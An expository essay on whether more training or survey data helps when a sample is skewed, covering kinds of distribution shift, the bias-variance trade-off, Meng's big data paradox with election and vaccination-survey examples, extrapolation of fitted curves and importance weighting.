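# Whether More Training Data Helps or Harms Out-of-Distribution Generalisation When the Sample Is Skewed

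## Skewed samples, target populations and the ways a dataset can grow

People who build machine-learning models generally expect a larger sample to give a better model, since chance irregularities matter less as cases accumulate. Many samples, however, are skewed. Because of how they were collected, their composition differs systematically from that of the target population, the one the model will be used on. A hospital's archive over-represents the kind of patient that hospital treats, and a survey over-represents people who answer surveys. Enlarging a skewed sample may improve predictions for the target population, leave them unchanged, or make them worse, depending on how the sample and population differ, where the new cases come from, and what the model does with them.

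In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept X-rays from a third, in Indiana, for testing. Patients averaged 63 years of age at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, and 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. Suppose a developer has only the 42,396 Mount Sinai images and wants to build a model for clinics all over the country. Would another 40,000 images from Mount Sinai help the model work in those clinics?

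The target distribution is the population of cases on which the model will be used (or, for an evaluation, the population its results are meant to describe). For this developer it consists of the radiographs of all those clinics. In-distribution (ID) performance is performance on held-out cases collected in the same way as the training data, which here means new images from Mount Sinai. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is performance on cases from some other distribution, and the one that matters to the developer is the target. Zech and colleagues call the two "internal" and "external" performance, and warn that clinicians who see only the internal figure may think a system is more accurate than it is. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) uses "OOD data" differently, to mean cases from another distribution that are included in the training set.

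### How a sample can differ from its target

Each case has an input x, such as a radiograph, and an output y, such as the presence or absence of pneumonia. The probability of meeting a given pair factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

where P(y | x) means the probability of the output given the input. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between sample and target.

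Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a model meant for adults of all ages might be trained on a sample of mostly elderly patients. This is covariate shift if a given image is equally likely to indicate pneumonia at every age. The review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also counts differences between scanners as covariate shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify these separately as "acquisition shift". This seems safer because a scanner affects how anatomy appears in the image, so the same pattern of pixels may not mean the same thing on two machines.

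Under label shift (also called prior probability shift, target shift or prevalence shift), the proportions of the outcomes, P(y), change while P(x | y) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, whose data are then used to train a model for the general population, where infection is much rarer. Label shift changes P(y | x) too, even though the disease itself looks the same everywhere. Suppose that a certain shadow appears in 80% of images with pneumonia and 10% of images without it, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, an image with the shadow shows pneumonia about 81% of the time. At the NIH's prevalence of 1.2%, it does so about 9% of the time. A model that has learned the 81% perfectly is badly wrong at the NIH, and more images from Mount Sinai would only make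 its estimate of that 81% more precise.

Concept shift is a difference in how the output relates to the input, beyond what a change in outcome proportions would produce. For example, what counts as local news depends on where the newspaper is. In medicine, Castro and colleagues note that centres may use different grading scales and so give the same scan different labels. The X-ray archives may contain some concept shift too. A rule-based language system derived the NIH labels from written reports, researchers trained a different system on 405 hand-labelled reports to label the Mount Sinai data, and human curators labelled the Indiana data. Some of the gap in pneumonia rates could therefore come from the labelling rather than the patients.

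If the target population can differ from the sample in any way, nothing about the target can be inferred from the sample. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the target contains the same pictures of cats and dogs, but with every label reversed. No number of training pictures would reveal the reversal, and neither would unlabelled pictures from the target. Any claim that more data helps when the sample is skewed therefore depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, even if it is unstated.

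*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a more literal kind of skew, sub-population shift, in which the sample and target contain the same groups of cases in different proportions. The effect on a model depends on what defines the groups. If input features define them, the result is covariate shift, and if the outcome defines them, it is label shift. The awkward case is a group defined by both an outcome and an incidental feature, such as cows photographed on grass. If nearly all the cows in a sample stand on grass and few of the other animals do, grass predicts "cow" in the sample but may not in the target. A feature that predicts the label in the sample but not (or not in the same way) in the target distribution is called a spurious cue. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) uses the cow example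 to illustrate how a model can come to depend on such a cue.

*Dive into Deep Learning* also gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The start-up had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. The two sets were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. *Dive into Deep Learning* classes this as extreme covariate shift. That label looks too mild, because the relation between blood and diagnosis had changed along with the mix of blood. In the sample, blood that showed signs of age nearly always came from a sick man, but among the men who would take the test, such blood would often come from a healthy one. The case better fits a description by Castro and colleagues, in which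 selection depends on both the input and the outcome and so creates an association that the population lacks.

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a spurious cue, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines the groups by combining the true label with the spurious feature. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, use four groups, the diseased and healthy patients at each of two hospitals. Suppose a test set has 4,900 healthy and 100 diseased patients from each hospital, and a model correctly classifies 98% of the healthy patients at both, 80% of the diseased patients at hospital A and 30% of those at hospital B. Its average accuracy is 97.1%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30%.

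### Bias, variance and the promise of more data

Suppose that someone draws many samples of the same size in the same way and fits the model afresh to each. The fitted results will scatter around their own average, and variance measures that scatter. Bias is the distance between that average and the right answer; the word carries no suggestion of prejudice. For squared error the two parts add up exactly:

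expected squared error = bias² + variance

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that this identity holds for any estimator under very mild conditions. For predictions of individual outcomes, the identity has a third term for noise that no model could remove.

In the definition of bias, the "right answer" has to be the right answer for the target population. A model fitted to Mount Sinai's patients might have almost no bias for those patients but a large bias for patients across the country. Skew contributes to the bias term because samples collected in the same lopsided way err in the same direction, and averaging over more cases cannot cancel an error they all share.

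In a toy classifier from De Silva and colleagues, put here in medical terms, each patient has one measurement. Healthy patients cluster around −μ and ill patients around μ, with a variance of 1 in each group. The classifier places its threshold midway between the two observed group averages. The right threshold is 0. Suppose all the training cases come from a clinic whose instrument reads 0.1 too high. This is concept shift, because a given reading means something slightly different there. With n cases, half of them ill, the fitted threshold has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 1/n.

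| Training cases | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error | Typical 95% interval for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.096 to 0.296 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.080 to 0.120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.098 to 0.102 |

The usual guarantee about sample size concerns variance. A learning algorithm minimises its average loss on the sample, where loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The user cares about the expected loss over the target distribution. If the sample comes from that distribution, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so four times as many cases halve it. De Silva and colleagues cite this standard result. If the sample comes from somewhere else, the average loss still converges at that rate, but to the expected loss over the population it came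 from.

Learning curves, which plot a model's error against the size of its training set, are subject to the same condition. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) observe that many claims about the benefits of scale come from settings where all the training data comes from one sampling process and the test set follows approximately the same distribution. Such curves are sound evidence about ID performance, but they are evidence about OOD performance only to the extent that the two are correlated.

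A skewed sample can still be useful. Under pure covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in the sample and the target population, so a model trained on enough cases of every kind could learn it from the skewed sample and apply it unchanged to the target. Castro and colleagues attach two conditions: the training data must cover the target's range of inputs, and the model must be flexible enough to fit the relation across that range.

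### Where the new cases come from

Same-source enlargement adds cases collected in the same way as the existing ones, so the skew stays constant while the number of cases in each group grows. If one patient in ten is under 40, enlarging the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of young patients from 100 to 1,000 but leaves their proportion unchanged. In practice, the skew rarely stays exactly constant, since the cases that are easiest to reach may well come first. The category is an idealisation, but it is useful because it separates the effect of size from the effect of composition.

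Added-source enlargement brings in cases from a new source, so the dataset's composition changes along with its size. Shen and colleagues study intensive-care records, where a hospital that has used all its own patients' records can add records from other hospitals. If it has 1,000 records and adds 9,000 from elsewhere, its own patients' share of the training set falls from 100% to 10%. Any change in performance might come from the extra size or from the new mixture, and separating the two takes some care in experimental design. Pooling can even create a spurious cue that neither source contained, if the disease is more common at one hospital and the images carry marks of their origin.

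A developer can also add cases from the target population, which are directly relevant but often the hardest to obtain. Their effect on the mixture depends on how many skewed cases are already in the training set. Adding 500 target cases to 50,000 others makes them about 1% of the training set, which barely changes its composition unless the developer gives them extra weight. Whether a batch counts as a new source or as the target depends on where the model will be used. The Indiana radiographs are foreign data for a model meant for New York and target data for one meant for Indiana. Some designs mix the two, as when Compton and colleagues test each model on data from two hospitals and add training data from one of them.

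### Three outcomes

Enlarging a sample can lower the error on the target distribution. In the table of thresholds, the expected squared error falls by about half as the sample grows from 100 to 10,000 cases, even though the skew stays the same.

Between 10,000 and a million cases, the error stays the same to three decimal places while the interval becomes ten times narrower, which is easy to mistake for an improvement. Developers commonly set aside a fixed share of their data for testing, so the test set grows along with the training set and the reported ID accuracy becomes more precise. This extra precision is not evidence about performance on the target population. It is also a mistake to say that the extra data harmed the model. Someone who trusts the narrow interval may make a bad decision because of it, but the model's predictions are no worse than before.

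The error can also rise, but only if the bias grows by more than the variance shrinks. This cannot happen in the toy example, where the bias is fixed and the variance only falls. The bias can grow when a new source moves the mixture away from the target, or when a learner gives more weight to a spurious cue after seeing more examples of it. Whether more data helps or harms may also depend on the measure, since average accuracy can go up while worst-group accuracy goes down.

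The same three outcomes apply to an evaluation set, but they concern the accuracy of the estimate, because adding test items does not alter the model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, stress that the estimate has its own bias and variance, with bias defined as the difference between its average value and the true figure for the target. If a model is right on 85% of target cases but on 95% of cases like those in the test set, 400 test items give an estimate of roughly 95%, plus or minus 2.1 points, and 40,000 items from the same source give 95%, plus or minus 0.2. Both estimates are about ten points too high. Adding items from the target would bring the estimate down towards 85%, while adding items from a source on which the model is even more accurate would increase the error.

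Even the narrower interval may be unjustified. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people.

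## Why a larger skewed sample gives a more confident wrong average

The error that skew causes in a sample average can be written as an exact formula. Meng (2018) developed it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* after an agency asked him whether a 5% survey or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population deserved more trust. The formula applies to the average of any quantity over a finite population. A model's accuracy is such an average, with each right answer counted as one and each wrong answer as zero, so the formula is relevant to safety test suites as well as opinion polls. It does not directly cover predictions about individuals, a harder problem that Meng leaves to a sequel.

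### The error of a sample average

Suppose that a population has N people and that each has a value Y, such as 1 for someone who plans to vote for a certain candidate and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for the people whose answers are in the dataset and 0 for the rest. The average of R over the whole population is f, the share of the population in the dataset. To get the sample average, one adds up Y over the people with R = 1 and divides by their number. Dividing both the sum and the number by N turns this into a ratio of two population averages:

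sample average = mean(R·Y) / mean(R)

Subtracting the true average, mean(Y), leaves the error:

error = [mean(R·Y) − mean(R)·mean(Y)] / mean(R) = Cov(R, Y) / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y across the population. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 for a share f of the people and 0 for the others has a standard deviation of √(f(1−f)). Hence

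error = ρ · √(f(1−f)) · σ / f = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of Y in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the value of Y. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. If people with high values are more likely to be in the dataset, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high.

A population of ten voters can illustrate the arithmetic. Five of them support the candidate, but the dataset holds three supporters and one opponent, so the sample average is 75% when the true average is 50%. The correlation is 0.41, the middle factor is √(0.6/0.4) = 1.22, and σ is 0.5. Their product is 0.25, which matches the 25-point error.

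The derivation is algebraic and assumes that the recorded answers are true, but it assumes nothing about how people entered the dataset. In practice, ρ is unknown because everyone in the dataset has R = 1, so the dataset alone does not show how R varies with Y. An analyst can calculate ρ once the true average is known, as it is after an election, or estimate it using a small trusted sample.

Under simple random sampling, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N. It therefore shrinks just enough as the population grows to cancel the effect of N in the middle factor, so a random sample of 1,000 estimates a country's average about as accurately as a city's. The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes this as the formal sense in which a random design reduces the correlation. When people select themselves into the sample, nothing makes ρ shrink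 as N grows.

### How 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

Meng's main example is the American presidential election of 2016. By his own rough guess, all the polls of the final weeks together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. For the correlation he used −0.005, a figure suggested by the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey whose raw answers he had compared with the election results. The minus sign means that Trump's voters were less likely than others to be in the data. With σ at about 0.5, as it is for any vote near an even split, the size of the error is

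0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The typical error of a simple random sample of m people is 0.5/√m, which equals 2.5 points when m is 400. That makes 400 the effective sample size for bias, meaning the size of a simple random sample whose average would have the same mean squared error. For a large population, the general formula is approximately

effective size ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

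*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) specifies that the comparison is with 400 randomly chosen voters who all respond, fully and truthfully. No real pollster has such a sample, so the figure measures the loss relative to an ideal, and an ordinary poll of 400 might not have done as well.

A 99.98% loss of effective sample size is plausible because a correlation of 0.005 corresponds to a believable difference in response rates. If half the population supports Trump, it means that about 0.95% of his supporters answer and about 1.05% of everyone else, so the others are roughly a tenth more likely to answer. The correlation is small because 99% of both groups are missing from the data. Meng makes a similar point, and adds that with a response gap one-tenth as large the effective size would still be only 40,000.

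The example is partly hypothetical, because nobody had pooled those polls into one dataset, and Meng took the correlation from a survey with far fewer respondents. There is some evidence that the correlation is stable in that survey. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeats the analysis for 2024 and finds a correlation of −0.0030 for Trump after a correction for turnout, and 0.0013 for Harris. With a correlation of −0.0030 and a sample of 1% of the population, the error would be about 1.5 points and the effective sample size about 1,100.

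### What stays fixed as the sample grows

Collecting more answers slowly reduces the error if ρ stays constant, because the formula's factor √((1−f)/f) falls as f rises. But there is usually no reason for ρ to stay constant when the new answers come from the same source.

Suppose a pollster sends ten times as many invitations and people respond as before. The share of all Trump supporters who respond rises from 0.95% to 9.5%, and the share of everyone else rises from 1.05% to 10.5%. Trump's supporters still make up 47.5% of the sample, so the error is still 2.5 points. Since the middle factor has fallen, ρ must have risen. The table compares the two assumptions for a population of 231.6 million with a true share of 50%.

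| Share recorded | Answers | Error if ρ stays at −0.005 | Error if response behaviour stays the same | ρ in that second case | Usual 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 232,000 | 7.9 points | 2.5 points | −0.0016 | ±0.20 points |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | −0.005 | ±0.06 points |
| 10% | 23 million | 0.75 points | 2.5 points | −0.017 | ±0.02 points |
| 50% | 116 million | 0.25 points | 2.5 points | −0.05 | ±0.01 points |

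The fourth column applies when the pollster adds respondents from the same source, and the effective size stays at 400 however many people answer. To follow the third column from 1% to 10%, the pollster would need 21 million new respondents of whom about 49.4% supported Trump, compared with only 47.5% of the first two million. The new respondents would therefore have to come from a better source than the first batch.

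The trend in the fourth column cannot continue all the way to a census. Once about 95% of the population has answered, all of Trump's opponents are in the data, so any further answers must come from his supporters. As those answers come in, the error falls to zero. A dataset that covers nearly everyone is therefore accurate, but very few datasets come near that point.

The distinction also affects Meng's answer on whether to trust a small survey or a large file. He compares a 1% random survey, to which 60% of people respond, with a self-reported file that covers 80% of the population. By his formula, the file is more accurate if its correlation is less than about 26 times that of the survey. If non-response has made the survey's correlation five times what random sampling would give, the limit for the file is about 0.0068. Meng notes that this is larger than any correlation he found in the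 election data, and that the file is the one to trust if those correlations are relevant. That condition matters because his election correlations came from samples containing a tiny share of the voters. A file covering 80% of the population, with supporters underrepresented to the same degree as in the table (47.5% of the file against 50% of the people), would have a correlation of 0.1, far above the limit. Its error would be 2.5 points, against about 0.17 for the survey.

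What Meng calls the law of large populations is ambiguous in a similar way. Dividing a poll's error by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives √(N−1) × ρ, where N is the population size. If ρ is the same in two states, the poll in the more populous state is therefore off by more standard errors. Meng found roughly this pattern across states in 2016, and *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* reports it again for 2024. The pattern can appear even when polls miss by the same number of percentage points in every state. If the same share of people responds in California and Wyoming, with the same bias, the error in points is identical, but it amounts to more standard errors in California because the larger sample there has a smaller standard error.

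### Shrinking error bars

The last column of the table shows the harm from enlarging the sample. An analyst who treats the 2.3 million answers as a random sample will report 47.5%, plus or minus 0.06 points, when the true figure is about 75 standard errors away.

Small samples offer some accidental protection against bias because their intervals are wide enough to often include the truth. If a source is biased by 2.5 points, and an analyst reports intervals of two standard errors on either side of the estimate, those intervals should contain the truth about 95% of the time. With 100 answers, the standard error is 5 points, twice the bias, and the intervals still contain the truth about 93% of the time. This falls to 84% with 400 answers, 50% with 1,600 and about 0.1% with 10,000. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong answer the big data paradox.

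When a sample grows by adding data from the same source, the bias stays the same, as it did for the clinic's faulty instrument, and only its share of the total error grows. Accounts of the paradox sometimes suggest that the error itself grows. The vaccine study below, for example, describes small biases as "compounded as sample size increases". Because the extra answers don't make the average worse, discarding some would only add noise. The remedy is to widen the stated uncertainty or find better data.

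### Vaccination surveys in the United States

The true value that a survey tries to estimate is rarely known, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the COVID-19 vaccine doses given in the United States. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares the CDC's figures for American adults from January to May 2021 with three online surveys. The largest, which the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, drew about 250,000 responses a week from users Facebook had invited. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave, and a survey by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had about 1,000.

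By mid-May the Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. The Axios–Ipsos estimate was 4.2 points too high by then, but over the whole period its 95% intervals contained the CDC's official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's counts were imperfect too, but allowing for a 5% error in them would still put the Delphi–Facebook overestimate between 14 and 20 points.

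Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective size below 10. If the true share is near one half, a random sample of nine people has a standard error of about 17 points, so any survey that misses by 17 points has an effective size of about nine, whatever its actual size. Effective size measures only how well the survey estimated the national average, so the survey may still have contained more information than nine interviews.

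Recruitment seems to explain more of the difference than weighting does. Facebook's weights left people without a four-year degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, the main variables they had from Facebook's scheme. This made the estimate 1 point worse, leaving it 2 points too high, while Delphi–Facebook's was 11 points too high. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access.

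About half of the people Ipsos invited responded, so its sample was also subject to selection, but only within a small, randomly chosen group. If 1,000 of 2,000 invited people respond, f within that group is one half and the middle factor of Meng's formula is 1. A correlation of 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated then produces an error of half a point. In a population of 255 million adults, the same correlation between being one of 250,000 volunteers and being vaccinated produces an error of 16 points. A small sample can still give a wrong average. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the official figure.

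The study is good evidence that a huge survey can be badly wrong even when its error bars are too narrow to see on a graph. It doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, because the surveys also differed in recruitment, weighting and question wording. The errors of the two big surveys grew from January to May, but the number of responses per wave stayed about the same, so something other than sample size must have caused the growth.

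### The defence of the large survey

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Delphi–Facebook survey, responded in *Big data, big problems* (2021) to an earlier version of the study, in which the effective sample size was 20. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but not that this made it a poor survey. It was designed to catch sudden changes in symptoms, city by city and day by day, which takes a very large number of responses. A bias that stays constant cancels out when one week's figure is subtracted from the next.

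They also showed that the error can grow even when nobody's chance of responding changes. In their model, one half of the population is twice as likely as the other to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey. Four in five respondents therefore come from the first half, and the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. When 15% of people are vaccinated, the survey gives 18%, and when 60% are vaccinated, it gives 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and ρ rises too. Reinhart and Tibshirani conclude that ρ is a poor measure of data quality for comparing different times or places. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that ρ can rise without a change in response behaviour.

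The model weakens the defence, though, because if the estimate is always 1.2 times the truth, every change is also 20% too large. Subtracting one week's estimate from the next therefore reduces the bias without removing it. Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

Reinhart and Tibshirani estimated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, one of the survey's worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. This is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss the survey because its effective sample size was 20, since a random sample of 20 people cannot rank 50 states. Their evidence on trends is weaker. In nearly every state, the survey's figures over time had a rank correlation of more than 0.8 with the official ones, but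 the share of people who have ever had a first dose can hardly fall, and any two rising series will have a high rank correlation.

Their last objection concerns false answers. Suppose an interviewer is so intimidating that everyone in a random sample claims to be vaccinated, when half of them are not. Solving Meng's formula for ρ would then give a large value, even though selection did not cause the error. Bradley and colleagues accept that a ρ calculated this way is an index of total error and no longer a true correlation. The objection does not affect their effective sample sizes, which depend only on how far the estimate was from the truth.

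### Levels and changes in India

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, tested both sides' claims with the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which had about 25,000 responses a week. Between May and September 2021, it overestimated the share of adults who were vaccinated by an average of 37 percentage points. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week, by the pollster CVoter, was 14 points too high. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey. Even after weighting, 74% of the Facebook respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of the population. The telephone survey closely matched the population on age, sex, education and rural residence but was still too high, so some of its bias must have come from factors its weights did not cover.

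The table above suggests that selection bias was worse in the Indian Facebook survey than in the American one. Yang and colleagues infer the opposite because the Indian survey had a smaller ρ (a median of 0.0040 against 0.0079). But the Indian survey reached a much smaller share of its population, and for a given bias in the answers, a smaller share means a smaller ρ. If it had reached as large a share as the American survey with its error unchanged, its ρ would have been about 0.025, three times the American figure.

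The survey measured weekly changes in vaccination far better than levels. The median effective sample size for the weekly change was 1,922 in India and 10,113 in the United States, where it was 15 for the level. The survey's operators were partly vindicated. The American survey was a decent guide to whether vaccination had sped up in a given week, with a median error of only 0.7 points on the weekly change. But the errors mostly ran in the same direction and added up, so it was a poor guide to total progress since February. Over about three months, its estimate rose 56 points, from 20.7% to 76.9%, while the official figure rose 46 points, from 15.6% to 61.9%. The survey therefore overestimated the rise by about a fifth.

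Yang and colleagues also looked at the gap in vaccination rates between women and men, which they could check only with the American data. The effective sample size was 1,999 for the gap, compared with 7 for the overall rate in the same analysis. Subtracting the men's rate from the women's removes the bias the two share, but some bias remained because the survey overestimated men's vaccination by more than women's. It put women about 5 points ahead, when the official gap was about 7.

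## When a larger training sample overcomes the skew and when it cannot

Collecting more answers from the same skewed source does not remove the bias in their average. A predictive model is often less affected by the skew, because it estimates how the output depends on the input. For example, a survey with too many graduates overstates the national vaccination rate if graduates are more often vaccinated. But a model that predicts vaccination separately for graduates and non-graduates can still be right about both groups, and more answers improve its estimates for both, including the smaller one.

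That works only if the graduates who answered resemble those who did not. Castro and colleagues note that the sample must also cover the target's range of inputs and the model must be flexible enough, though a correct guess about the form of the relation between inputs and outputs can sometimes make up for missing coverage.

### A curve sampled over half its range

Suppose that the true relation is y = x², that the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model will face inputs lying evenly between 0 and 2. An analyst who fits a straight line by least squares gets, with enough data,

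slope = Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

intercept = mean(x²) − slope × mean(x) = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6

so the line tends to x − 1/6. On new cases between 0 and 1 it looks like a good model. It accounts for 94% of the variance in y, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.07. At x = 2, however, it predicts 1.83 when the answer is 4, a miss of about 2.2. Over the whole target range its typical error is 0.82, eleven times the in-distribution figure. More cases between 0 and 1 only fix the line more firmly in place.

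The table gives the approximate typical error at x = 2 for the line and three other models, assuming each recorded y has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Training cases | Straight line | Quadratic | Fifth-degree polynomial | Copy the nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.30 | 57 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 0.003 | 0.57 | 3.0 |

The quadratic has the right form, so as the sample grows, its three coefficients converge on the true ones and its error at x = 2 keeps shrinking, even though no training case lies above x = 1. The fifth-degree polynomial can also match the true curve if its extra coefficients are zero. But small errors in those coefficients cause large prediction errors at x = 2, and until the sample reaches about 68,000 cases, this model does worse than the straight line, which has the wrong form.

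The last column shows results for a model with no assumed form, which returns the output of the nearest training case. Between 0 and 1 it follows the curve closely. For any input above 1 it returns roughly 1, so at x = 2 it misses by 3 at every sample size. The data don't constrain a flexible model in that region, so its predictions there come from its own rule for filling gaps. A neural network also has such a rule, but it is harder to write down.

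The analyst cannot determine which column to trust from data between 0 and 1, however large the sample. If the true curve followed x² up to 1 and then stayed flat, the training samples would look the same. At x = 2, the nearest-case model would then be right and the quadratic would be 3 too high.

### What the right form is worth

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derives a case in which a larger sample overcomes the skew for linear models. The error on the target population is the noise that no model could remove plus a term that depends on the distance between the fitted and true coefficients. Because the true coefficients are the same in the training and target populations, this term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, even though every case comes from the skewed sample.

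Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend the result to a wide class of models and work out how much the skew costs. Once the sample is large enough, their bound on the avoidable error on the target is proportional to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely a case from the sample or the target determines the model's parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the sample came from the target, the trace would be the number of parameters, which is 3 for the quadratic. With training inputs between 0 and 1 and a target reaching to 2, the trace is 129. A large enough skewed sample can therefore match the accuracy of a representative one, but it needs 43 times as many cases.

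Ge and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, no other method can beat ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Their proof requires the model to be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation. They suggest that modern models are large enough for this to be approximately true.

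The suggestion seems premature for neural networks. A network that can express the true relation may still learn a different one. The formula also requires I_S to be invertible, which fails if two parameter settings give the same outputs on every input in the sample but different outputs on the target. More data of the same kind would not separate them, and the bound would be infinite. Ge and colleagues cite a proof by Ma and colleagues (2023) that unweighted fitting is suboptimal for a class of flexible kernel models.

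### Importance weighting and its cost in variance

When a model cannot express the true relation, the best fit depends on where the cases lie, and it makes sense to have the sample imitate the target. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira (2000) set out in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gives each training case the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_sample(x)

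where p is the density of inputs at x. A kind of case that is five times as common in the target as in the sample counts five times. The analyst then minimises the average of w(x) × loss instead of the plain average loss. Under covariate shift, this weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target.

Suppose that 90% of the training inputs for the curve now lie between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, while the target inputs are still split evenly between the two halves. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the lower half and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the upper. As the sample grows, a straight line fitted without the weights tends to 1.62x − 0.44, and its mean squared error on the target, excluding noise, is 0.162. Weighting the fit changes the limit to 2x − 0.67 and lowers the error to 0.089. No straight line has a lower error on the target, but this one still misses the curve by 0.67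 at x = 2.

Weighting increases variance, because chance errors in the heavily weighted cases count for more. A weighted average of n cases is about as noisy as an unweighted average of (Σw)²/Σw² cases, which in this example is 36% of n. If only 1% of the inputs lie in the upper half, each gets a weight of 50. In a sample of 1,000, about ten cases carry half of the total weight, and the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 40 cases.

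Drawing more data from the same source helps here. A sample of 100,000 with the same 1% in the upper half has about 1,000 cases there, and its weighted average is as precise as a plain average of nearly 4,000 cases. The sample is just as skewed, but it now has enough of the rare cases for weighting to be effective. Without the weights, the line would still fit the lower half at the expense of the upper.

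If the model has the right form, the weights have no bias to remove and only add noise. According to Ge and colleagues, Shimodaira showed that in this case the unweighted fit is better than any weighted fit as the sample grows. Some critics therefore argued that analysts could skip weighting and use a sufficiently complex model. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, reply that an overly complex model has a huge variance, as the fifth-degree polynomial did. An analyst with limited data usually has to accept a model that is somewhat too simple, and the weights matter for such a model.

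Estimating the weights requires a set of inputs from the target, but not their outputs. One could estimate the two densities separately and divide, but Sugiyama and colleagues point out that density estimation is hard when there are many features. Their method looks directly for weights that bring the distribution of training inputs as close as possible to that of the target inputs. It assumes that every kind of input has some chance of appearing in the training data. That assumption fails in the original example, which has no training cases above 1 to give more weight.

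### Which selection can be corrected

Whether weighting can work at all depends on why some cases entered the sample and others did not. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, recorded) = P(y | x) × P(recorded | x, y) / P(recorded | x)

If the chance of entering the sample depends only on x, the last two terms cancel. The sample then shows the true relation between x and y wherever it has cases, and importance weights can correct the mix of inputs. If the chance also depends on y, the terms don't cancel, and the sample shows a distorted relation.

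Suppose that 20% of people with a certain symptom have a disease, and that people with the disease are three times as likely as the others to enter a hospital's archive. Then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8) = 43% of the archived people with the symptom have the disease. A different population, in which the true rate is 43% and the disease has no effect on who enters the archive, would produce the same records. A researcher could not tell the two populations apart even with ten million of these records, but could do so with a small random sample of the population or reliable outside knowledge of how much more likely people with the disease are to be archived.

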